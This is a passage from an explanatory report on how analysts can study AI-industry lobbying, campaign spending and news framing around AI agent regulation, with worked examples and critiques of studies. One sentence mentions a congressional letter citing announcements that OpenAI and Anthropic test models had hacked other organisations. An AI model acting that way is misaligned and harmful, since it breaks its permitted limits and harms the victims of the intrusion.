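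NIST has not yet chosen a design. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the discussion on October 27, and the NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, still invites comments on its page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project will start with agents inside organisations and leave unknown agents from outside for later, so it won't at first help a shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent.

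The centre takes comments by email, with no fixed closing date, and reviews them on a rolling basis. It has released a summary of the comments on its February paper, but an analyst who wants to know which company suggested a particular sentence may need the emailed comments themselves, which are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act.

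## Reading lobbying and campaign-spending records

NIST's docket contains what companies told one agency about AI agents. To find out whom else they approached, an analyst can use the quarterly reports that lobbyists file with Congress and those that campaign groups file with the Federal Election Commission. Journalists often cite the totals as evidence of the industry's power. The records contain names, dates and dollar amounts, but almost nothing about how anyone framed the problem.

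### One lobbying report, field by field

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, people generally have to register as federal lobbyists if they contact certain officials at least twice for pay and spend at least 20% of their time on lobbying. According to GAO, the audit agency for Congress, Form LD-1 registers a lobbyist for a client, LD-2 reports the lobbying, and LD-203 lists certain political contributions.

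The LD-2 is the most useful of these for studying influence. The table shows its main fields, with entries from a *Lobbying Report* (2026) dated April 8.

| Field | Entry | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income or expenses | One total per client, rounded to the nearest $10,000 | How much went on each issue |
| General issue area | GOV, the code for government issues | Whether the client wanted a rule, a contract or something else |
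| Specific issues | "Engaging with a new custom AI platform." | What the platform does, and what the client asked for |
| Bodies contacted | Senate, House, Energy Department, Interior Department | Which officials, on what dates and how often |
| Lobbyists | Four people, with their earlier government jobs | Who met whom, and what they said |

The entry for specific issues suggests that someone was introducing a product, perhaps to sell it to the government. A keyword search would still count this as AI lobbying, along with campaigns against new laws. The product might be an agent or a chatbot.

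The lobbyists' earlier jobs are more informative. All four had worked for Democrats, one as director of floor operations for Nancy Pelosi when she was Speaker of the House and another as chief of staff to Senator Chris Coons. Their experience is evidence of access, because former staff know whom to contact.

Some filers describe their issues more fully. A report filed with the U.S. Senate (2026) under the science and technology code lists the "funding and development of security surrounding advanced research in artificial intelligence". But even this description doesn't show whether the client wanted to obtain a research grant, support a security requirement for AI laboratories, or oppose one.

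Some attempts to influence policy never appear in these reports. A written answer to a request for comments in the Federal Register doesn't count as a lobbying contact, so a company could submit comments to NIST's docket without reporting them. Consultants who give strategic advice but don't contact officials don't have to register either. The federal reports also leave out lobbying of state legislatures, the source of most binding AI law.

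### Searching the reports for agents

AI has no issue code of its own. Filers choose a broader category and mention AI in the free-text field, as Public Citizen's Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) explain in *Generative Influence*. An analyst therefore has to search the text. Searching for "agent" alone also finds insurance agents, real estate agents and biological agents. Phrases such as "AI agent" and "agentic" avoid most of these false matches but miss filers who use other words.

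Many lobbying reports use words other than "agents" for subjects that may involve them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) summarises the lobbying reports for April to June. Anthropic listed export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, and OpenAI listed copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy. The summary doesn't mention agents, but both companies sell them, and lobbying on "cybersecurity" could easily include the hijacking of agents.

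Even searches for AI in general miss some relevant work. A lobbying firm's report for the chip maker Nvidia described the subject as "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. Tanglis and O'Grady warn that any phrase search will undercount, because a company lobbying for data centres may write only "energy infrastructure". A bank lobbying over who pays when an AI agent buys an unwanted laptop might write "payments".

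Searching for bill numbers, NIST and, in recent reports, "super intelligence" helps. A researcher can also check the keyword search by reading all the reports for the same months from companies known to care about agents, such as those that answered NIST's request. If the search missed most of the reports that seem relevant, its totals are too low to support a claim about trends.

#### Matching a report with a public comment

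A company's frame may appear in its public comments, but it doesn't appear in its lobbying reports. The analyst needs a comment on the same subject as the report and from about the same time, preferably sent to an agency that the report also names. Analysts also need to take care with company names, because Google lobbies through three legal entities and OpenAI through two, and outside firms file separate reports for the same client.

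Anthropic, for example, commented in NIST's agent docket, which closed in March 2026, that existing definitions of an incident don't fit agents. Its lobbyists then reported contacts with the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, between April and June. They may have repeated the argument there, but Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and the contacts could have been entirely about those. The comment is good evidence of how Anthropic framed the issue in public, but only a clue to what its lobbyists said in private.

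### Why the totals disagree

Public Citizen, the consumer group for which Tanglis and O'Grady wrote, counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, 26% of all federal lobbyists. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* (2026) puts lobbying spending by the top technology and AI companies at more than $100 million, while Issue One, a campaign group, gives a figure of $71 million for eight companies. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent a combined $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September 2026.

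These figures measure different things:

| Count | What it includes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanglis and O'Grady: 3,570 people | Anyone who reported lobbying on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in 2025 | One mention counts the same as a full-time job |
| Bloomberg Government: almost $130 million | Lobbying firms' income from reports that matched a list of AI keywords | Omits reports that companies filed themselves, and includes fees for other issues |
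| *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*: more than $100 million | Federal lobbying by the largest technology and AI companies | Covers every subject, and omits other industries |
| Issue One: $71 million | Federal lobbying by eight technology companies | The same, with a shorter list |
| Project On Government Oversight: $7.5 million | Federal lobbying by three companies in one quarter | Covers every subject, and omits Google, Meta and Microsoft |

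Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. They found 6,110 pairs in 2025, up 265% since 2022. They sometimes call the pairs "lobbyists", as when they write that corporate interests had 5,016 lobbyists, or 82% of the total. The 82% fairly measures how far business dominates the reports, but quoting 5,016 as a headcount would be a mistake, since it is more than the number of people in the study.

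Some of the growth may come from AI spreading into other subjects. The number of clients rose from 304 in 2022 to 1,024 in 2025, and the American Hospital Association and Walmart had 28 AI lobbyists each. "Every client has AI embedded now," the head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government. A hospital lobbyist who has worked on the same payment rules for years is counted as an AI lobbyist after adding AI to the list of issues. Intuit, which makes tax software and belongs to the Agentic Futures Initiative, ranks fourth with 51 lobbyists, many of whom probably spend more time on tax than on agents.

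The Bloomberg Government total has a similar problem. If a client pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on taxes, trade and AI, the total includes the whole $100,000, because firms don't have to divide their income by issue. The keywords also include "smart glasses" and "internet of things". Not all of the money supports the AI industry. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million.

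Adding companies' reported lobbying expenses to lobbying firms' reported income would count some money twice. A company with its own lobbyists includes what it pays outside firms in its reported expenses, and those firms report the same payments as income.

Totals for the same companies can also differ between sources. Project On Government Oversight found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent 22% more in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) gives second-quarter figures of $1.2 million, $1.97 million and $1.25 million, or $4.42 million in total. The higher count may include the outside firms' reports. Comparing the first source's third-quarter total with the second source's second-quarter total would give a rise of 70% instead of 22%. Trends are safer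 to use when one team has counted every quarter in the same way.

The companies most associated with AI are still not the biggest spenders. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter. Its lobbyists also work on issues like children's online safety, so that sum can't be read as spending on AI rules.

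Organisations in the EU's transparency register estimate their lobbying costs once a year, in broad bands, and list the EU laws they are trying to influence. Commissioners and members of the European Parliament separately publish their meetings with lobbyists, so an analyst can often find out which official met a company and when. US filings give more frequent and more exact sums, but only the name of the department lobbied. Neither system requires a company to state its position on each law.

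### Two election networks with opposed aims

AI companies, executives and investors also pay for election campaigns, mainly through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks spent most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms, and they wanted different laws.

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, wants light regulation and federal preemption of state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. The Brockmans' money is not OpenAI's, so an analyst shouldn't code the network's demands as the company's without other evidence.

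*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money not go towards elections, but the gift may free other donors' money for campaigns.

A spokesperson for Leading the Future said it was "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The network says it supports common-sense rules to protect children and improve privacy. But Common Dreams reports that its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state-level regulation and has urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that includes preemption. Public First, a rival network, says it supports tighter regulation than Leading the Future does.

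As with lobbying, the totals depend on what people count. In April, Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Two months later, WYSU (2026), a public radio station, put the amount at more than $75 million. The larger figure is the network's own and includes its affiliates, which may explain the difference.

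*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants to limit money in politics, counts over $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors. The $79 million that Stan reports is what AI super PACs spent on 68 House and Senate seats. The rest of the donations may have gone to state races, staff or nonprofits, or may be unspent.

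Campaign Legal Center describes the donors as a small group trying to elect candidates who will advance "their preferred policies". That describes their motive fairly, but the Center combines Anthropic's and Andreessen's money in one total, even though their networks backed opposite policies. By late June, groups favouring stronger safeguards had spent more on the elections than their opponents, nearly $28 million against $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). This conflicts with the claim of an advocate quoted by Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

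### Advertisements about anything but AI

Many of the advertisements this money paid for don't mention AI. A news story carried by ArcaMax in June quotes one for an Oregon congresswoman: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down." Another told Utah voters that President Trump trusted their congresswoman. The groups behind the ads have names like American Mission and Jobs and Democracy PAC, so a viewer would have little reason to connect them with AI.

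One exception was an advertisement that a group called Alliance for a Better Future ran in the Kansas Senate race. The ad promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit" (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

An analyst could measure how common such exceptions were by applying the same codebook to the advertisements as to public comments. Tech Oversight Project's *AI Super PACs* (2026) provides a library of the advertisements. The group campaigns against the large technology companies, and it last updated the library in June, before the general election. It also can't collect every digital advertisement, so a count would need other sources as well.

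An advertisement about drug companies can help a candidate win and show other politicians what an industry network might spend for or against them, even though it can't persuade voters that AI rules are red tape. If a legislator drops a bill on AI agents because they fear such a campaign, the industry has influenced the rules without framing the issue.

### What the midterm results can show

The most expensive AI contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

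Leading the Future could count the result as a win because its target lost. But if Lasher votes for the same rules, the spending will have changed who holds the seat but not the policy. The campaign may also have frightened legislators elsewhere, though the result isn't evidence of that.

Win rates are an even poorer guide, because many of the candidates would have won anyway. According to a news story posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries and one had lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, examines the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods AI donors copied. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

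Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election in November, mostly on safe seats. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where, by Stan's account, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million backing the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

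The losses don't prove that the money had no effect or backfired. Democrats won both chambers, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own network had spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who lost in November. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, so it could have defeated a candidate whatever the networks spent.

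Totals that combine industries can also mislead. White calculates that cryptocurrency and AI groups spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the first twelve competitive races called. But cryptocurrency groups spent about $64 million of the losing-side total on one Senate race in Ohio, so the comparison is weak evidence about AI groups.

### When the threat of rules causes the spending

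Lobbying records are good evidence of priorities, timing and access. If a company starts reporting work on AI safety standards, it cares about them enough to pay someone to lobby on them, and the date of the first report shows roughly when it became active. The number of lobbyists is evidence of access. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 in the first quarter of 2026, or more than one for every two members of Congress, according to Fortune (2026).

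The records can't show whether lobbying or campaign spending changed a decision. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their evidence is that lobbying grew and no law passed. Most federal AI bills would have failed anyway. Industry groups also have a reason to credit their own lobbying, since their members pay for it. The head of the recording industry's trade group, for example, told Bloomberg Government that its side's lobbying was beginning to produce results.

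Reverse causation is another difficulty. Companies lobby more when they expect a rule that could hurt them, so high spending and strict rules can go together even if lobbying weakens every rule. In an invented example with 20 states, companies spend heavily wherever a legislature is seriously considering payment approvals for AI agents.

| | 10 states with a serious bill | 10 states without one |
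| --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying in each state | $2 million | $100,000 |
| States that pass the rule | 6 | 0 |
| States that would have passed it without lobbying | 8 | 0 |

A researcher who compared the two groups would find that the states with 20 times as much lobbying passed more rules, and might conclude that lobbying had backfired. In fact, lobbying stopped two bills, but measuring that effect requires the last row, which nobody can observe.

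Companies' spending can also look more effective than it is if they spend mainly where they expect to win, as many super PACs do.

Anthropic's spending is an example of this problem. The company spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, up 26% from the first. In June, the last month of that quarter, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls, and Anthropic's models went offline while the company tried to negotiate. A chart would show its lobbying and the restrictions on it rising together. The lobbying is very unlikely to have been meant to bring about the restrictions, but the quarterly total doesn't show how much Anthropic spent before they were imposed.

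The dispute can't explain the whole trend either, because Anthropic had increased its lobbying in every quarter but one from the end of 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The company was also growing quickly during that time and had more to protect. The Project On Government Oversight links the wider rise in spending to the prospect of regulation, citing a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress. That is a plausible cause, but the count doesn't show which bills worried the companies.

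In the Bores race, too, much of the spending came after regulation. New York had already enacted the RAISE Act by the time of the primary, so defeating Bores could not stop it. The campaign is therefore better evidence of how donors respond to a law than of how they prevent one.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing bills that were equally likely to pass before the lobbying began, judging by earlier votes or the number of sponsors. They can also look for a change in lobbying that was unrelated to the bill, such as a trade group closing its office in one state because its largest member went bankrupt. If similar bills then did better in that state than elsewhere, lobbying would be a more convincing explanation. There may be no such comparison for a single rule on agents, so the analyst would have to rely on dated drafts and records of meetings.

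## Measuring news coverage and testing whether frames change minds

News articles contain the arguments that lobbying reports leave out. Because the articles are dated, an analyst can count how often reporters describe AI agents in a company's terms, then check whether officials started using the same terms afterwards. Showing that the coverage changed anyone's mind is much harder, and the best evidence on that comes from experiments.

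### Sampling and coding the news

Suppose a trade group opposes a rule requiring AI agents to get approval before every payment. In March, the group starts calling the rule a "click tax", and an analyst wants to know whether the press adopted the phrase.

The choice of outlets depends on whose attention matters. Members of Congress read national newspapers, a state legislator may care more about the local paper, and the trade press may be the first to use an industry's phrase. The count should begin well before the campaign starts in March, so that there is a baseline.

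A simple word search returns many articles that aren't mainly about AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 English-language news organisations for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from January 2022 to September 2024. They got 48,201 articles, including false matches such as stories about Air India. They then tested four filters on 100 hand-labelled articles. The best filter used a language model to identify each article's three central topics and kept the article if AI was among them. This left 8,924 articles, or 19%, so anyone who coded all the search results would mostly be coding articles about other topics.

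If that is still too many to read, the analyst can draw a random sample. If 20% of a sample of 400 articles use a frame, that estimate has a margin of error of about four percentage points. A sample of this size is large enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but not from 20% to 23%. Newspapers also reprint stories from news agencies. Thirty copies of one story reflect a single reporter's choice of words, so the analyst should treat them like form letters in a docket.

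Coders can use the same codebook for articles as for public comments, with extra fields for each person quoted. Software can do some of this work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Toward AI-Powered Source Audits* tested seven AI models on articles from the *New York Times* and the Associated Press and found them surprisingly good at extracting quotations. Finding out whom a speaker works for takes more research, since a newspaper may call someone a professor and leave out a second job at a technology company. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* checked CVs, university web pages and news articles to see which prominent AI scholars had industry ties.

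To find out who used "click tax" first, the analyst lists every dated use in press releases, company blogs, testimony, social media and the news. If the trade group's press release came out on March 3, a newspaper used the phrase on March 5 and a senator repeated it on March 20, the order fits the claim that the group spread it. A columnist's use in February would count against the claim, though not decisively, because companies often brief reporters before publishing. This method works only for unusual phrases. People have complained about "red tape" for decades, so the first use in a database doesn't show who spread the phrase.

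### Is AI news unusually negative?

Piper and Pearman asked two language models to state the moral of each article in a sentence, pick two or three keywords and rate its tone. Compared with articles from China, India and the Middle East, North American articles were more often about scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, and less often about development, prosperity and cooperation.

For comparison, Piper and Pearman also coded 4,000 of the articles that their filter had rejected. In North America, the estimated chance that an article was negative was 33% if it was about AI and 41% if it wasn't. In the other regions it was 13–15% for AI articles and 15–25% for the rest. This suggests that negative AI coverage in North America reflects generally negative news there rather than particular hostility to AI. An executive who complains that American reporters have singled out AI would have to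 explain why their AI articles were less likely to be negative than the others. So would a critic who thinks that ordinary negative coverage proves the press is independent of the industry.

Articles with cautionary morals were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than elsewhere, but only 5.0 points more common after adjusting for tone. The adjustment may go too far, because the measures of tone and caution partly overlap. For example, an article about an AI system that harmed someone is negative because of the harm.

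The keywords are also imprecise. Human raters judged 96% of one model's keywords and 82% of the other's at least moderately relevant, but the two models' keyword rankings agreed only weakly to moderately. "Caution" covers any warning about risk, including the many that AI companies issue, so it isn't the opposite of an industry frame. The articles concern AI in general and stop in September 2024, before agents were widely on sale, so they can't show how reporters frame agents.

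### Who gets quoted

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) reports a study by Barakat's team of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry and 6% for civil society organisations. Of everyone mentioned, the shares were 61% and 3.5%. The 67% and 6% figures are widely repeated as shares of the *Times*'s quotations about AI, and Birhane and colleagues give them in roughly that form, but the study counted people rather than quotations.

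Counting the people quoted and counting the quotations can give very different answers. If an article quotes three executives once each and one campaigner six times, executives are 75% of the people quoted but supply only 33% of the quotations. The industry's share of quotations in the *Times* could therefore be higher or lower than 67%.

Barakat doesn't say how many *Times* articles the team read, and the
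 article covers one newspaper for three months. At least one of the *Times* articles, about a lawsuit by the social media company X against a group that studies online hate, is hardly about AI. Business reporters naturally quote the companies they write about, so part of the 67% reflects which stories the paper chose to cover. It would help to know the equivalent figure for the paper's coverage of banks or drug companies.

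Birhane and colleagues also cite an analysis of 1,000 articles in which corporate actors were by far the most quoted and no civil society voice was among the 25 most quoted people or organisations. A top-25 list is a poor measure of the balance between two sides. If 25 companies were quoted 20 times each and 100 campaign groups five times each, the list would contain only companies, even though each side had 500 quotations.

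Being quoted is also different from having one's frame adopted, since a reporter may quote an executive in order to contradict them. Barakat cites a *Times* article in which the reporter wrote that "tech leaders capitalize on anti-China fervor in Washington" while civil society groups and academics warn that talk of competition could hurt efforts to regulate AI. Barakat fairly objects that the sentence doesn't credit any of these critics by name. But the reporter uses the critics' frame by treating the race with China as a tactic, and a count of sources would not show this.

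Barakat observes that the *Times* called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert", which is closer to evidence of framing. To measure whether a news outlet has adopted a frame, coders should record the problem and remedy given in the headline and in the reporter's own words, and record what sources say separately.

### Which moves first

McCombs and Shaw could not tell whether the press led voters or followed them, because they compared the two over a single period. With weekly counts of articles and official activity, an analyst can at least check which changes first. One common method, vector autoregression, predicts this week's official activity from earlier weeks' official activity and news. If adding the news improves the prediction, researchers say the news leads.

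Congress holds few hearings on any one subject, so researchers usually add speeches, letters or social media posts. Researchers should date a hearing from the day the committee announces it, because reporters preview scheduled hearings.

Even a perfect lead can be misleading. In this invented series, AI agents make a wave of unwanted purchases in week 2 and again in week 6.

| Week | Incident | Articles about agents | Official statements about agents |
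| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| 3 | | 12 | 1 |
| 4 | | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | Yes | 20 | 1 |
| 7 | | 12 | 1 |
| 8 | | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | | 4 | 1 |

The correlation between articles and statements in the same week is −0.56. Matching each week's statements with the articles from two weeks earlier raises it to exactly 1. A trade group that had been feeding stories to reporters could present this as proof that its publicity influenced the government.

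But the officials may not have read the news coverage. They could have heard about the purchases from their own complaint hotlines and needed two weeks to clear a statement. Reporters publish within a day, so the coverage would always come first, even if it had no influence on the officials.

The analyst needs weeks when an incident got little coverage, or when coverage rose without an incident. If a third incident happened during an election and got only four articles, but officials still made five statements two weeks later, the news probably wasn't the cause. If the trade group's campaign produced 20 articles in a quiet week and officials then made more statements than usual, the group's claim would be much more plausible.

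In one example of officials responding to events, an August 2026 letter from Rep. Casar's office (2026) urged the Speaker of the House to hold hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies. The letter cited recent announcements by OpenAI and Anthropic that their test models had hacked other organisations. News coverage may have brought those announcements to the signers' attention, but in a statistical model that includes only articles and official statements, the letter would appear to be a response to the coverage alone.

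### Congress, the *Times* and Twitter

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is the main test of this kind on AI. It covers 2017 to 2019 and uses 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to detect three frames: innovation, ethics and competition with other countries.

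The table shows how much one group's messages rose above their weekly average when another group's rose by one standard deviation, a fairly large but not unusual increase. Asterisks mark results that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Relationship | All AI messages | Innovation | Ethics | Competition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public to Congress | 22% | 20% | 13%* | 4%* |
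| *Times* to Congress | 13% | 18% | 14%* | 4%* |
| Congress to *Times* | 8% | 9% | 6%* | 1%* |

Congress averaged fewer than seven AI tweets a week in this model, so the 22% increase is about one and a half tweets. Schiff concludes that members of Congress may listen to the public and the media mainly when the subject is AI's economic side. Over the three years, the competition frame grew from almost nothing to about a quarter of Congress's AI tweets, with no sign that the public or the *Times* was driving it.

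These percentages compare messages sent in the same week, so they can't show who spoke first. The *Times* and Congress each appear to influence the other, as they would if both were reacting to the same events. Schiff acknowledges this, and also fitted models with lags of up to two weeks to address some of these problems. Schiff uses both methods to reach the wider conclusion that the public leads Congress's attention to AI but has no special influence on attention to ethics.

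An article or tweet counts as using a frame if it contains even one keyword from that frame's list, so longer texts are more likely to count. By this measure, 90% of *Times* articles used the innovation frame, compared with 19% of public tweets, and 69% used the competition frame, compared with 4% of tweets. Most of that gap could be due to length.

"The public" here also means people who put #AI in their tweets. Schiff notes that they probably differ from the academics and campaigners who focus on AI ethics. Many may have worked for technology companies or wanted to sell something, in which case some of the apparent public influence would be the industry's. The study doesn't separate industry accounts from others, so readers can't check this from the totals.

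State legislators matter more than Congress for most binding AI rules, and they may respond to different influences. *Bottom Up?*, a study of more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021, covers many issues, not just AI. According to a summary by PoliSciData, state legislators responded reliably to members of Congress and strongly to people in their own states, while regional media had a more moderate effect. A company that placed its frame only in local newspapers might therefore be using one of the weaker channels.

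### What senators and witnesses said

Time-order studies reduce a frame to a few keywords, so they don't show how officials use an idea after they adopt it. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, read testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach identifies three ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators accepted: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values, so it should be regulated lightly.

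The example about benefits is persuasive because the claim became stronger as it passed from the company to the senator. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the first hearing that the company hoped its tools would one day help with climate change and cancer, but that its current systems couldn't do so. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without the qualification.

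For the other two ideas, Leach's own examples show senators speaking before companies. Nvidia's William Dally told the third hearing that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at the first. Leach says that industry representatives linked AI to American values before senators did. Yet the company witness quoted on the dangers of a Chinese approach spoke at the fifth hearing, and Senator Chris Coons had expressed worry about Chinese AI at the first. The senators may have picked up both ideas from companies before the hearings began, or they may already have had them, since by Schiff's count members of Congress were tweeting about AI competition by 2019.

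Leach also overstates the industry's share of the witnesses. The paper says participants were overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen, but its appendix lists 21 people. By the appendix's labels, eight of the 21 (38%) were purely from the industry and another five had some present or past tie to it. Those five include a former OpenAI employee who testified at a hearing on insiders' perspectives, and former employees don't necessarily speak for the companies they left.

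Leach did not report using a second coder for the testimony or how often each idea came up. He looked for shared understandings, so the analysis was likely to miss disagreements. He cites Blumenthal's comparison of AI to a gold rush with no rules as evidence that senators thought AI was inevitable, but the comparison is also an argument for regulation. The paper is a good source of frames to look for in later hearings on agents, but it can't show where senators got them.

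### Sending emails to every state legislator

An experiment avoids the problem of the false lead. If researchers decide at random who gets which message, an incident in the news affects every group equally, so any difference between the groups is due to the message or to chance.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) tested framing on real officials. In late 2021, the two researchers, one of whom also conducted the Twitter study, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each office received one of six versions of the email, which framed AI in terms of either technological competition or ethical implications. Under each frame, some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group got only background on the organisation. One story was about the United States and China,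 and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

The researchers measured whether anyone clicked a link, registered for a webinar about AI or attended it. Compared with the control group, engagement was 28% higher among offices that got expert information and 34% higher among those that got a story. The similar results surprised the researchers because people in AI policy put so much weight on technical expertise.

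Those are relative increases. If 5% of the control group had engaged, a 34% increase would bring the figure to 6.7%, or fewer than two extra offices per hundred.

The study detected no difference between legislators' engagement with the ethics frame and the economic competition frame. Schiff and Schiff (2024) add in their later account, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, that this was true regardless of party. The result counts against the idea that talk of a race with China is especially effective at getting politicians' attention. It doesn't show that the two frames have the same effect on policy, because the researchers did not measure what legislators wanted afterwards. A legislator who clicks on the China story may then want fewer rules, while one who clicks on the Williams story may want to ban facial recognition.

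Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did states that had not yet passed a law on AI. Industry might therefore be most likely to reach legislators about agents before a state passes its first AI law, which fits what Wei and colleagues' interviewees said about the period before anyone drafts a law.

The results may not carry over to a company's email in 2026, because the sender in the study was a nonpartisan think tank and AI was less partisan at the time. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, based partly on a survey of 129 state legislators, notes that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan and examines whether that will last. Among the public, the race frame already appeals more to Republicans. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was important for the United States to be the leader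 in AI.

### Surveys about safety, innovation and China

Researchers can survey many more people than a legislature has members, and can ask them about policy directly. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features vary independently, researchers can work out how much each one affects the choice.

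People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly 56% of the time against 44%. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and in China it was too small to distinguish from chance. The preference held for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. People with high education, high incomes and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others did, so legislators and advisers who come from that group may do the same.

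This experiment varied the policy, not the argument for it. A trade group can learn from it that a bill presented as pro-innovation starts at a disadvantage with the public, but not whether talking about innovation would persuade anyone. Few people oppose "safety" in the abstract, so part of the 12 points may be a reaction to the word. Someone who prefers safety in general may still dislike an agent that asks permission for every purchase.

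Polls that mention China test something closer to the industry's argument. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter AI rules even if the country might lose its lead to China. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question included this trade-off. A survey of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 gave similar results.

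The race frame does not seem to turn most voters against regulation, but a poll like this can't measure how many it does turn. Measuring that would require asking half the sample the same question without mentioning China. If 75% supported stricter rules without the mention and 55% with it, the frame would have reduced support by 20 points, even though a majority still favored stricter rules.

GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early test of the China frame, a survey experiment on messages about an arms race. The researchers concluded that communicating the dangers of such a race requires explaining the policy trade-offs.

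People may also react to who delivers a message instead of how it is framed. Voters who distrust a warning about red tape from OpenAI may still be persuaded by the same warning from a shopkeeper. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, used a design that can separate the two effects. Their experiment with 2,142 Americans varied both the source of a message and whether it presented AI's environmental effects as good or bad. The same design would suit arguments about AI agents, particularly since trade associations often ask small businesses to speak for them.

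### When people hear both sides

Most framing experiments give each person one argument, but people following a political debate usually hear more than one. The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault raised this objection in 2004 and tested it with questions such as whether a city should let a hate group hold a rally. People who read only about free speech became more willing to allow the rally, and people who read only about the risk of violence became less willing. Those who read both arguments tended to answer according to the values they already held.

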